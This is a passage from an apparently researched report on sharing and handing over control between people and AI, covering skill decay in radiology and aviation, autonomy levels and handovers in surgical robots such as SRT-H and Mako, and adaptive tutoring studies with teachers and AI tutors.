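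The less experienced Norwegian doctors also learned little from the AI. It helped them while it was on, but their odds of finding a polyp afterwards were almost the same as at the start, despite about 17 months of further experience (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34, adjusted for differences between the doctors). Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so a modest gain or loss could have gone unnoticed.

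### Scheduled practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator if manual control was impossible. A simulator can teach general strategies, but its programmers cannot include faults that nobody has foreseen.

Casner's team recommended that pilots get extra practice in flight or on simulators, and Inside Science reported that some airlines encourage pilots to turn off the autopilot occasionally. However, Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* describes airline policies that restrict manual flying, and pilots who avoid it for fear that flight-data monitoring will flag their deviations. A schedule for manual flying would at least show pilots that the airline wants them to practise.

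How much practice pilots need is uncertain. The pilot studies above compared people who already had different amounts of practice, or tested a single group, and none randomly assigned pilots to fly by hand on a schedule. None of the 35 studies in Johnson's analysis of adaptive automation measured long-term skill retention, and only two tested how well people did the task by hand afterwards. One found no significant difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation.

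Getting people to practise without AI may also be hard. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. These were paid online workers with no long-term reason to learn Trio, so professionals may be more willing to practise without it. Still, a hospital or airline that relies on voluntary practice should check that staff are doing it.

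### The cost of always choosing the better party

The switching rules described earlier give the lead to whichever party is expected to do better on the current case or over the rest of the task. None of them accounts for the practice the other party loses.

Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 X-rays a month. A program can read 950 of them, and it reads 92 per cent of those correctly. The other 50 are unusual and go to a radiologist, who is right on 90 per cent of ordinary images and 80 per cent of unusual ones. If the program reads all the ordinary images, the hospital gets 0.92 × 950 + 0.80 × 50 = 914 correct readings in the first month. If the radiologist reads 190 of the ordinary images to stay in practice, it gets 3.8 fewer correct readings that month.

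Now suppose 50 images a month are too few to maintain her skill. Her accuracy on unusual images stays at 80 per cent with the extra practice, but without it falls by 2 percentage points a month until it reaches 60 per cent.

| Month | Correct readings if the program reads all ordinary images | Correct readings if the radiologist reads 190 of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 914 | 910.2 |
| 5 | 910 | 910.2 |
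| 11 | 904 | 910.2 |

Always choosing the better reader gives worse monthly results from the fifth month, and a worse running total after nine months. In the long run, practice is worthwhile when

n · a < w · t · s.

Here n is the number of practice cases, a is the AI's accuracy advantage on them, t is the number of cases on which the human must take over, and s is the accuracy she would lose on those cases without practice. The weight w is how many times as bad an error is on a takeover case as on an ordinary one. With w = 1, the example gives 190 × 0.02 = 3.8 on the left and 50 × 0.20 = 10 on the right.

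Practice on live cases isn't always worthwhile. If the program were 6 points better than the radiologist on ordinary images, the left side would be 11.4. If she had to step in on only 10 images a month, the right side would be 2, and practice would be worthwhile only if errors on those images were about twice as harmful. Bainbridge's point about reliable automation raises a difficulty here, because people who step in less often need more practice, but that practice is harder to justify on live cases. Practising on old X-rays with known diagnoses would avoid this problem, since it takes the radiologist's time but puts no patient at risk. If the program eventually learns to read the unusual images too, her lost accuracy on them will matter much less.

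A trainee is worse off under the same rule. If she reads 70 per cent of ordinary images correctly, the program is still more accurate, so she never gets to read any. The hospital may not notice the problem until the experienced radiologist retires and the unusual images go to someone who never learned to read the ordinary ones.

A hospital can estimate a and t from its own records, but it would have to follow radiologists with different amounts of practice to learn how fast their skill fades and how much practice they need to keep it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI use show much more clearly how people use the skills they have than whether they are forming new ones. Practice cases would help fill this gap if radiologists read them before seeing the program's answer.

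## Surgical robots that share and return control

A surgeon who hands part of an operation to a robot must still be able to finish it herself, perhaps at short notice and with both hands busy. According to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), robots assist in almost a quarter of operations in the United States. Most only copy the surgeon's movements, so the surgeon leads throughout, but some now carry out parts of an operation themselves.

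### Levels of surgical autonomy

In 2017, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots in the journal *Science Robotics*:

| Level | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | Copies the surgeon's movements | The da Vinci robot in ordinary use |
| 1: Assistance | Guides or limits a tool that the surgeon moves | Mako, used for knee and hip replacements |
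| 2: Task autonomy | Carries out a task that the surgeon has specified and started | Robodoc, which mills bone along a planned route |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | Proposes plans and carries out the one the surgeon approves | STAR, a suturing robot tested on pigs |
| 4: High autonomy | Makes medical decisions while a surgeon supervises | A robot that plans and performs a whole gallbladder removal under supervision (hypothetical) |
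| 5: Full autonomy | Operates without a surgeon | None |

At levels 0 and 1, the surgeon always leads. From level 2 up, the robot leads for at least part of the work, because it keeps deciding its next movement unless someone stops it.

A surgical robot's level of autonomy depends on regulation and perceived safety as well as technical ability. Mako and Robodoc both cut bone to fit an implant, but Mako leaves the surgeon to move the tool. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) finds little technical reason for this and attributes it more to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval process and to how much of the procedure seemed safe to give to a computer.

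Robots at levels 0 to 3 have been used on patients, though few are above level 1. Audrey Lee and colleagues (2024) classified 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023, and put 86 per cent at level 1 and 6 per cent at level 3. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* instead puts most commercial systems at level 0. Much of this disagreement probably comes from different definitions, because the scale Lee and colleagues used starts at level 1. No robot at level 4 or 5 appears to be in routine use in 2026.

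### One operation, several levels

These levels describe a task, so a single operation can involve several of them. Axel Krieger, a roboticist at Johns Hopkins University, told Science Friday that the FDA had recently approved a camera system that follows the surgery by itself. When it is running, the robot leads on the camera while the surgeon leads on the instruments, so no handover is needed and the operation has no single leader.

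*Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that act on their own while a surgeon leads the operation, and about 70 per cent of them involved camera guidance. In one, the camera changed its behaviour as the software recognised each phase of the task, and ten participants finished about a quarter faster. Other robots did part of the surgical work. In a suturing study, the robot took over handling the needle when it sensed certain forces and rotations, which cut the total time by 20 per cent.

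The studies in the review used simulators, artificial models or tissue outside the body. By contrast, *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that controlled the camera throughout complete operations on living tissue. The surgeon had a lower workload and a better view than with a human assistant.

Control of the instruments could pass between surgeon and robot much more often. *ImitateCholec*, a set of recordings for training surgical robots, divides just one phase of gallbladder removal into 17 tasks. The lead could change at any of the 16 points between those tasks, and it would change at all of them if the surgeon did every other task herself. Unexpected problems could add more switches.

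### How control passes

Surgeons often have no hand free to signal a switch. For *NeuroClick*, Hummel, Burzer and colleagues (2026) observed three brain operations at a German hospital, where the surgeons relied mainly on foot pedals. During one operation, a pedal slid out of reach under the table. Surgeons can also use voice commands, but these can interfere with the team's conversation or trigger an action by accident.

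Hummel and colleagues built an earpiece that detects when the surgeon clicks her teeth. In a simulated operation, 20 neurosurgeons felt more in control of the microscope with the earpiece than when they asked an assistant to adjust the microscope. Asking was faster, but the assistant was always available in the simulation, which is not true of every operation.

On a da Vinci surgical robot, pressing the clutch pedal disconnects the hand controls from the instruments, which stay still while the surgeon moves her hands to a more comfortable position. This pauses her control but doesn't switch roles, because nobody else takes the lead.

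The Mako robot stops the tool from leaving the planned cutting area. The surgeon still leads, because she chooses each movement within that boundary. Other robots wait for the surgeon to approve a plan, which gives her time to think. But she can only judge what the plan shows, and the tissue may move once the work starts.

A surgeon can also let the robot work and correct it by voice, or hold down a button for as long as she wants it to continue. These methods differ in what happens if she does nothing:

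| Method | If the surgeon does nothing |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The robot stays still, because only she moves the tool |
| Approval of a plan | The robot waits |
| Spoken correction | The robot carries on |
| Button held down | The robot stops acting on its own |

A hold-down button also saves the time needed to find a control. In an experiment at King's College London, described below, an AI could push a wire through a model of the blood vessels at up to 40 millimetres per second. If a clinician took half a second to notice a wrong turn and release the button, the wire could move another 20 millimetres. If she took 2.72 seconds, the average takeover time in driving studies, it could move 109 millimetres, about a quarter of the route. But someone who freezes or tightens her grip in an emergency keeps the button pressed and the machine running.

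### From STAR to SRT-H

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) was an early demonstration that a robot could lead surgery on delicate soft tissue. In 2022, it stitched together sections of bowel in live pigs through small incisions. It generated plans for the stitches, and the operator chose one. According to The Robot Report, it needed specially marked tissue and a tightly controlled setting. The review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes a form of shared control in which the balance between surgeon and robot depends on the software's confidence.

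Krieger's group then built a robot that decides more for itself. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, had it perform the clipping and cutting phase of gallbladder removal. The robot places three clips on the artery and three on the bile duct, then cuts each of them between the clips. It uses a da Vinci and two AI models. Every three seconds, a planner looks at the latest camera images and produces three outputs:

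- an instruction for the next task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube
- a corrective instruction, such as moving the right arm to the right
- a flag that determines which of the two instructions to follow.

The other model turns the chosen instruction into about two seconds of movement.

The researchers trained both models on about 17 hours of demonstrations with gallbladders from 34 pigs. In some demonstrations, they deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as just after a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover. Recovery matters because the procedure has 17 tasks. If each task succeeded 99 per cent of the time and any failure ended the operation, only 84 per cent of operations would succeed (0.99¹⁷).

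SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders it had not seen before, without a surgeon stepping in. According to ZME Science, it corrected itself six times per procedure on average. The project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), shows it missing a grasp, overshooting with the clip applier and aiming a clip at both tubes at once, and recovering each time. If every mistake had required a surgeon, each operation would have had about six extra role switches.

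According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the robot paused for routine help from people, who loaded new clips and changed its tools, as a nurse normally would. The lead did not change during these pauses, because the planner still determined the next step.

The planner also made mistakes. It chose the right next task 97 per cent of the time, set the correction flag correctly 95 per cent of the time, and picked the right correction from 18 options 70 per cent of the time. At 20 decisions a minute, a 5 per cent error rate would mean about one wrong flag a minute. Most of these errors must have been harmless or quickly reversed, since every operation succeeded.

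Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 63 per cent (the lower end of a 95 per cent interval). The organs came from dead animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing, though the robot coped with red dye that imitated blood. In a small comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than one expert surgeon but took about 41 per cent longer. Krieger said the team ran it slowly so they could intervene.

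Surgeons never had to take over during the SRT-H experiment, so it provides no evidence on how well they could. A real handover might come halfway through placing a clip, after the surgeon has been watching for minutes, and with the tissue in a position the surgeon did not choose. Spoken correction would avoid some handovers, because SRT-H can respond to commands such as "grab the gallbladder head", which let the surgeon redirect it without taking the controls.

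### Steering a wire with and without AI

*Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of actual switches of control between clinicians and an AI. The test covered one step in mechanical thrombectomy, a stroke treatment in which a specialist guides instruments through the arteries to remove a clot. Few doctors can do this, and brain tissue dies when treatment is delayed. A robot could let a specialist treat patients in distant hospitals, and AI might help less experienced doctors.

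The study involved ten specialists in this kind of procedure, one trainee in general interventional radiology and two medical students. They steered a guidewire through a 3D-printed model of one patient's arteries, from the aortic arch to one of two arteries in the neck. They watched the wire on live X-ray and had four minutes per attempt. The clinician and the AI could share the two steering movements, rotating the wire and pushing it forward, in different ways.

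The AI had learned only in simulation. It received the positions of three points near the tip of the wire, the target, and its own recent positions and last action, but no map of the vessels. Fischer and colleagues compared six modes, two of which had two versions:

| Mode | Who rotates the wire | Who pushes it | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Clinician | Clinician | 100% |
| Direct robot control | Clinician | Clinician | 95% |
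| AI advice on a screen | Clinician | Clinician | 92–97% |
| Split control, AI rotates | AI | Clinician | 92–97% |
| Split control, AI pushes | Clinician | AI | 38% |
| Hold-down button, fixed section | AI while pressed | AI while pressed | 92% |
| Hold-down button, clinician chooses when | AI while pressed | AI while pressed | 97% |
| AI alone | AI | AI | 23% |

The AI alone had succeeded 81 per cent of the time in simulation. The route was unusually long for such research, about 425 millimetres, so small errors in tracking and movement could build up. Entering a wrong branch also ended the attempt, because the AI could not recover. Clinicians controlling the robot directly made a median of one such mistake per successful attempt and usually got back on course. SRT-H had learned from demonstrations of recovery, which may help explain why it did so much better alone, although the two tasks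 are very different.

Fischer and colleagues argue that working with a clinician made an imperfect AI usable. The comparison with the AI alone supports this, but it does not show that the AI helped the clinician. The two hold-down versions together had 78 attempts, the same number as direct robot control. If those attempts were split evenly between the two versions, the percentages correspond to 36 and 38 successes, or 74 in total. Direct robot control also works out at 74 successes.

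The shared modes were not clearly faster either. Successful attempts took a median of 64 seconds with direct robot control and 72 seconds with the hold-down button, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median was 29 seconds by hand. Practice on the same model may have made the manual attempts faster, since everyone did them last, but the robot also had a noticeable delay and gave the clinician less sense of touch.

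The two split modes had very different results. When the AI rotated the wire, the clinician could wait until it pointed into the right branch before pushing. When the AI pushed, it sometimes advanced the wire before the clinician had finished turning it, and could trap it in the wrong vessel. Whoever pushes the wire decides when to commit to a branch, so the two modes can put different parties in the lead at that moment even though both give the AI half the controls.

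Participants who could choose when to use the AI most often did so at the start, in the aortic arch. They also used it near a difficult fork, often after their own attempts had failed, and took control back when it chose a wrong branch. Some used it on easy stretches to move faster and steered the critical parts themselves. Sometimes the AI left the wire in an awkward position, and the clinician had to correct this before going on. It would be easy to overlook this extra work when assessing the effects of switching control.

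Eight of the 11 doctors ranked working by hand first. Two ranked the hold-down button first, and one ranked it last. None ranked direct robot control first or last. The mode in which the AI pushed the wire came last for six doctors, and the on-screen advice came last for four. Several found the advice confusing because it showed the AI's rapid small movements instead of its target.

The participants included almost a tenth of Britain's specialists in this field, but the group was too small to rule out modest benefits. The model represented only one patient's arteries, without blood flow or vessels that stretch. A better AI could also change the result. In this experiment, the AI helped mainly by taking over when the clinician wanted it to, and the main danger was that it could commit the wire when the clinician was not ready.

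### The team behind a Mako operation

The King's College experiment had one clinician and one AI, but in a real operation several people may have to act before control can pass. For *The Choreography of Care* (2026), Vermeulen, Dwyer and colleagues spent over 80 hours in a hospital, watched 15 Mako operations and did ten interviews. They found that surgeons, nurses and robot specialists coordinated partly through unspoken cues, and that responsibility moved between them as the work changed.

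Stryker, which makes the Mako surgical robot, requires a technician called a Mako Product Specialist to be present during surgery. Vermeulen, Caldwell and colleagues interviewed five of these specialists in Australia for an earlier study, *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration in Surgery* (2025). The handover starts well before the surgeon touches the tool. Before the surgeon can cut, the specialist pushes the robot, which weighs about 400 kilograms, into place, crosses the room to move the software to the cutting stage, and returns to unlock the arm. If the robot is in the wrong spot, the surgeon may have trouble cutting.

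The specialists also help when the robot stops the surgeon. If the surgeon moves outside the boundary, Mako prevents her from cutting. New users tend to watch the patient, so the specialist has to tell them to move. Experienced surgeons watch the screen and trust it. In very hard bone, the saw can vibrate so much that the arm stops. One specialist said surgeons get frustrated when this happens repeatedly. The surgeon has not agreed to stop and may not know why the arm did, so the specialist must explain the problem while trying to fix it.

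People outside the surgeon's view can interrupt the work too. In one case, someone knocked the tracking camera without telling the specialist, which led to a connection error and a half-hour delay. If someone moves a marker that tracks one of the patient's bones, the team may have to register that bone again so that the robot's map matches the patient.

These interviews show how a team can make a switch work, but not how often it fails. The specialists regarded the surgeon as the decision-maker but sometimes guided less experienced surgeons through the robotic part. One would suggest another approach to a struggling surgeon, but only tactfully. Someone who knows the robot better than the surgeon may therefore hesitate to speak up when it matters. The specialist also has a commercial reason to be careful, because the hospital is the manufacturer's customer.

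### The surgeon's standing duty

The surgeon keeps her professional duty when the robot or the specialist takes over part of the work. The American College of Surgeons holds the primary surgeon personally responsible for the patient's welfare throughout an operation. Stryker's *Surgeon overview*, a training page for Mako, describes the surgeon as controlling the arm and directing the specialist throughout the case. Krieger also expects surgeons to supervise robots such as SRT-H at all times.

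Manufacturers have an interest in this position because it leaves the final judgement to their customer, but there are good reasons for it. The surgeon decides whether to use the robot, knows the patient's condition and can stop the operation. Patients also need someone who can explain what happened, and a robot cannot do that.

Regulators have also mostly relied on the surgeon's duty. Yang and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the FDA regulates medical devices, while professional bodies oversee the practice of medicine. A robot at level 5, and possibly at level 4, would be a device that also practises medicine, so this division would no longer work. The European Union's AI Act puts some of the burden on manufacturers, who must design high-risk systems that a person can oversee, override and stop.

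Ethicists writing about surgical robots often keep a doctor in charge but separate the kinds of responsibility. Shane O'Sullivan and colleagues (2019) distinguished accountability, liability and culpability, and considered a culpable robot unthinkable with current technology. Any blame must then fall on people, but not necessarily on the surgeon. Surgeons already answer for trainees they supervise, but they can question trainees and gradually learn what they can do, and trainees can share the blame.

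Whether it is fair to blame the surgeon depends on what she could have done. Suppose a clinician in the King's College setup sees the wire enter the wrong artery and keeps pressing the button. She had the information and an easy way to stop, so blaming her seems fair. Now suppose someone moves a marker on a patient's bone without telling anyone, and Mako allows a cut in the wrong place. The surgeon's screen may have shown no sign of the error. She should still have to explain whether the team made the required checks, but if it did, she deserves little blame.

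A robot that corrects itself creates a harder case. SRT-H recovered from about six mistakes per operation. A surgeon who stepped in at every one would interrupt it needlessly and might make matters worse, while one who always waited could miss the mistake that the robot would not correct. Afterwards, it may seem obvious that she should have intervened. At the time, the misplaced clip may have looked just like the ones the robot had put right. Her duty to supervise would be more reasonable if the robot displayed its next instruction before acting and left her enough time to object. (Philosophers discuss related conditions under the heading of meaningful human control.)

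The surgeon also has to be fit to supervise. Krieger suggests that robots could help late in the day, when a surgeon may be tired, by doing parts of the operation while she watches. But tired people may not watch well, and Bainbridge's point about the limits of vigilance applies even to alert people. If surgeons also lose practice, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests could happen, they may become less able to supervise while still having a duty to do so.

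The surgeon should remain answerable for the whole operation, including the robot's part, but her share of the blame should depend on whether she had enough warning, time and skill to prevent the harm. The hospital is largely responsible for giving her these, because it schedules the operation, trains the staff and decides how fast the robot may run. Manufacturers have duties too, and product liability law determines whether they have to pay for a defective robot. A specialist who notices a problem should have a duty to speak up, and the hospital should make clear before the operation that specialists may tell the surgeon to stop.

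## Adaptive tutoring: program, learner and teacher

A tutoring program should leave a pupil able to solve the next equation herself, so it hasn't done its job if it just solves this one for her. A surgical robot, by contrast, has done its job if the patient recovers, even if the surgeon learns nothing. In tutoring, the program can lead by choosing the next problem, the pupil by deciding how to tackle it, and the teacher by overruling both. If the lead always went to whoever would do best on the current step, the pupil would never get it, just as the trainee radiologist never got to read an X-ray. The program therefore has to give her the lead before she is the best at the task, and it needs some way to estimate when she is ready.

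### Estimating what the pupil knows

Many programs make this estimate with Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s. For each skill, such as subtracting the same number from both sides of an equation, the program keeps a probability L that the pupil has mastered it. It also uses three fixed numbers: the chance g that a pupil without the skill guesses right, the chance s that a pupil with the skill slips, and the chance t that a pupil learns the skill from one attempt. After a right answer, Bayes' rule gives

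L′ = L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g],

and after a wrong answer it gives

L′ = Ls / [Ls + (1 − L)(1 − g)].

The pupil may also have learned something from the attempt, so the new estimate is L′ + (1 − L′)t.

Suppose L starts at 0.30, with g = 0.2, s = 0.1 and t = 0.1. The program chooses the problems until L reaches 0.95, and then the pupil chooses:

| Answer | L′ | New L | Who chooses the next problem |
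|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | 0.30 | Program |
| Right | 0.66 | 0.69 | Program |
| Wrong | 0.22 | 0.30 | Program |
| Right | 0.66 | 0.69 | Program |
| Right | 0.91 | 0.92 | Program |
| Right | 0.98 | 0.98 | Pupil |

If she gets the next problem wrong, L falls to 0.89. With a single threshold she would lose the choice at once, although even a pupil who knows the skill slips one time in ten. Hysteresis prevents this by setting a lower threshold for taking the choice back than for giving it. If the lower threshold is 0.80, she keeps the choice after one mistake and loses it after two in a row, when L falls to 0.55.

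The estimate is reliable only if the answers are the pupil's own. If a pupil who knows nothing copies three right answers from a chatbot, L rises from 0.30 to 0.98 and the program lets her choose her own problems. Copied answers should not count as evidence, but the program cannot tell them from real ones. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) suggests that this is a common problem. It analysed millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform, comparing problems that were more and less susceptible to AI, and supervised and unsupervised work. It concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time learners spent on problems and how much they learned from them.

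### Withdrawing hints

The pupil can also gain the lead within a problem, as the program gradually gives her less help. For 3x + 5 = 20, the program might first ask what she could do to both sides, then suggest dealing with the 5, then tell her to subtract it, and finally give the answer. As she improves, it waits longer before the first hint and stops earlier in the sequence. Teachers call this temporary support "scaffolding" and its withdrawal "fading".

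Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, contrast three AI tutors. One gives answers, another keeps asking questions and never relents, and the third gives more support when the learner stalls and less once she makes use of it. A pupil who is stuck cannot use the lead that the second tutor leaves her, though that tutor may look the most educational.

A student can also try to talk a chatbot into giving her the answer. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a design in which separate software limits how much help the tutor can give each turn, without reading what the student writes. Only the instructor can unlock the full solution. This keeps a persuasive student from getting too much help, but a student also can't raise the limit by explaining exactly why she is stuck. Excessive refusals count as failures in this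 design, because frustrated students may go back to an ordinary chatbot.

Students say they want to do the thinking themselves. In a survey of 330 students, *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) found that 74 per cent wanted an AI tutor to step in when they got stuck partway through a problem, but only 23 per cent wanted it to do so when they were distracted. More than half wrote that the tutor should never give the answer directly. Students may behave differently when they have a deadline and access to a chatbot, as the experiments below show.

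### Dividing the work between teacher and program

Inge Molenaar, in a chapter for the OECD (2021), adapted the car industry's six levels of automation to education:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 0: Teacher only | The teacher does everything |
| 1: Teacher assistance | Technology gives the teacher information, for example on a dashboard |
| 2: Partial automation | Technology takes over specific tasks, such as choosing problems, while the teacher monitors |
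| 3: Conditional automation | Technology handles more tasks and signals when it needs the teacher |
| 4: High automation | Technology handles most tasks without the teacher |
| 5: Full automation | Technology handles everything |

Level 3 depends most on a good handover, because the teacher may be busy with another pupil when the signal comes. These levels describe only how the teacher and the technology divide control. When a pupil earns the right to choose her own problems, she gains some of the lead, but the class can stay at the same level.

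Holstein, Aleven and Rummel, in *A Conceptual Framework for Human–AI Hybrid Adaptivity in Education*, ask instead what teacher and program can do for each other. They distinguish four kinds of help, each of which can go both ways:

| | Program helps teacher | Teacher helps program |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Prompts the teacher to reconsider a goal | Sets what the program should aim for |
| Perception | Shows which pupils are stuck | Adds that a pupil has problems at home |
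| Action | Finds practice material that fits the teacher's explanation | Writes new hints |
| Decisions | Suggests how to help a group | Replaces an activity the program chose |

Some of these are still only ideas, but teachers already override programs regularly. A program based on mastery keeps a pupil on a skill until she knows it, whereas a teacher has to get the whole class through the curriculum. Holstein and colleagues report that teachers often push slower pupils ahead, sometimes knowing that it may harm their learning. Here the teacher may accept the program's estimate of what the pupil knows and still choose a different next step for her, so a better estimate of L would not resolve the difference.

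Teachers can also change how much the AI leads during a lesson. *ClassAid* (2026) presents a system for programming classes and describes an instructor who starts everyone in a mode that encourages independent thinking. After about ten minutes, she notices unusual behaviour and changes the mode for several students. In the second half, she switches the whole class to an automatic mode, in which the system adjusts its support to each student's performance.

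### Alerting the teacher

In 2018, Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven tested Lumilo, smart glasses that show a teacher which pupils may need her help while they work with a tutoring program, with 286 pupils and 8 teachers in 18 classes. Pupils learned more when the teacher had the full alerts than when she had a simpler monitoring tool or no tool. According to the education magazine Tes, the glasses seemed to shift teachers' time towards weaker pupils, which narrowed the gap in learning. Pupils also tried to cheat the program less, even when the teacher had only basic data. The researchers suspected that pupils worked harder because they knew someone was watching, so part of the benefit may not have depended on switching the lead.

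Lumilo marks a pupil as idle after two minutes without activity, and as struggling after three or more failed attempts to master a skill. It also flags rapid guessing and abuse of hints. Jin, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects*, showed these triggers to nine maths teachers, who most often gave priority to idleness and misuse. The teachers did not want to respond to every signal themselves, and most preferred to let classmates help first. One said that a pupil who had already had help twice should probably get one-to-one support later. They also stressed fairness, which is difficult with more than 30 pupils.

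Teachers' stated aim of spreading help evenly does not match the logs Jin and colleagues studied, which covered 339 pupils at ten American schools. Teachers recorded helping a pupil in 364 of 9,565 pupil sessions. Pupils who had received help before got it in 6.8 per cent of their sessions, compared with 2.6 per cent for the others. Teachers were more likely to help pupils who were idle during the session, but a pupil who had been idle in one session was somewhat less likely to get help in the next. Teachers may have returned to the same pupils because those pupils needed more help. The model of who got help cannot rule this out, since it included idleness but not struggle. Teachers had to press a button to record their help, so the logs probably miss some of it.

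Help was associated with more learning in the same session but not in the next one. The second result is weaker than it looks because of how Jin and colleagues measured learning. They counted a skill as learned when a statistical model estimated the chance of a right answer at above 80 per cent, using only the pupil, the skill and the amount of practice. If a teacher's explanation made the pupil's next attempts more accurate without leading to more practice, this measure would mostly miss it.

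A school can decide in advance who should start the handover instead of relying on alerts. Gurung, Gao and colleagues, in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, studied 635 pupils who practised maths with a program while human tutors supported them by video. Tutors checked in on pupils with below-median test scores, spending about 7.5 minutes on each per session, while the stronger pupils had to ask for help. Growth in test scores was 61 per cent higher in the spring than in the autumn, when everyone had only the program, and time spent on the work was 25 per cent higher. All the pupils had access to human tutors in the spring, with no comparison group, so part of the rise could have another cause. Among pupils near the median, it made no significant difference who started the help. Overall, growth was higher among pupils whose tutors came to them, although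 this result just missed significance (p = 0.065).

A tutor who waits for learners to ask can miss some who need help, because a pupil who has misunderstood something often doesn't know it. The ADL Initiative, a US government programme on learning technology, describes a course with unlimited free access to human tutors by chat. Most students never used it, while a small group took up most of the tutors' time. Some of the students who never asked may have needed no help.

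Giving teachers more information does not always help them. In interviews for *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), teachers wanted to know which pupils were struggling and how far each had got, early enough to act but without having to monitor everything. Teachers in *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) most valued a list of the questions pupils had asked the AI most often, but found the summaries of pupils' engagement ambiguous.

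### Practising with AI and taking a test alone

The best-known experiment on AI tutoring comes from Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. They randomly divided nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils into three groups. After a maths lesson, one group practised with a GPT-4 chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used a guarded version, which had instructions to help pupils find the answer without giving it away, as Tech & Learning's *High school math students used a GPT-4 AI tutor* explains. The third group had no AI. Everyone then took a test without AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such trials, also gives the test results in standard deviations (SD):

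| Compared with pupils without AI | Practice | Test alone | Test alone, in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | +48% | −17% | −0.19 |
| Guarded tutor | +127% | Little or no difference | −0.01 |

Bastani and colleagues found that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch, and many evidently gave up the lead when a step was difficult. The guarded tutor largely prevented the harm. It more than doubled pupils' practice grades but did not make them better at maths than pupils who practised without AI. Practice results with an AI are therefore a poor guide to whether a pupil is ready to lead. A program that used those results for knowledge tracing would have given control to pupils who knew no more than those who practised without AI.

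An AI tutor can still help pupils learn. The same survey describes a trial with 759 secondary-school pupils in Nigeria, in which those who practised English with a chatbot scored 0.24 SD higher on a test without AI and 0.21 SD higher on the regular school exam. The subject may explain part of the contrast, since pupils practise English by writing to a chatbot but can have it do their algebra for them.

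In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 American middle-school pupils to practise with an AI tutor or with ordinary computer support. They also varied whether pupils had to show mastery, defined as three correct answers in a row, before moving on. The pupils with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right.

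The mastery rule led more pupils to get three answers right in a row but did not by itself improve results on a test a week later. A streak of right answers on similar problems may show only that a pupil remembers what she has just done. Combining AI with the mastery rule gave the most promising results, but the gains were only marginally significant and were mainly on material from the first exercise.

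### AI and human tutors in the same lesson

The AI in these trials worked directly with pupils, whereas Tutor CoPilot advises the human tutor. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested it in a trial in the southern United States (*Tutor CoPilot*, 2024), in which tutors taught maths by text chat to pupils aged roughly 8 to 12. About half of the 783 tutors could press a button to get three suggested replies, which they could edit, replace or ignore. The tutor therefore kept the lead and decided when to ask for advice.

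The trial included 1,013 pupils and 4,136 sessions over about two months. Pupils passed the short test at the end of a session 66 per cent of the time when their tutor had the tool and 62 per cent when the tutor did not. Among pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, the pass rate was 65 per cent with the tool and 56 per cent without it. Tutors with the tool more often asked pupils to explain their thinking and less often gave generic praise. Some tutors complained that the tool's suggestions were too advanced and that they had to simplify them.

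Wang and colleagues estimate that using the tool in a session raised the pass rate by 14 points. Since access raised it by 4, tutors must have used the tool in fewer than a third of sessions. Pupils made no significant gain on the end-of-year maths test, but they moved between tutors with and without the tool, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting a gain. The trial also had no group that the AI taught alone. The weaker tutors may have improved because they combined their own knowledge of the pupil with good advice, or because the AI was the better tutor.

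*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a British trial that gave the AI a larger role. Google's LearnLM model drafted every message in some of the chats on Eedi, a maths platform, and one of 17 qualified teachers approved, edited or replaced each draft before the pupil saw it. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts only if a human approves.

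The trial ran for seven weeks in 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools. Ninety-one pupils received written hints when they made a mistake, and 74 received tutoring. For each tutoring session, the platform randomly assigned either a human tutor alone or LearnLM with a human tutor checking its work.

| Success after a mistake | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a tutor checking |
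|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

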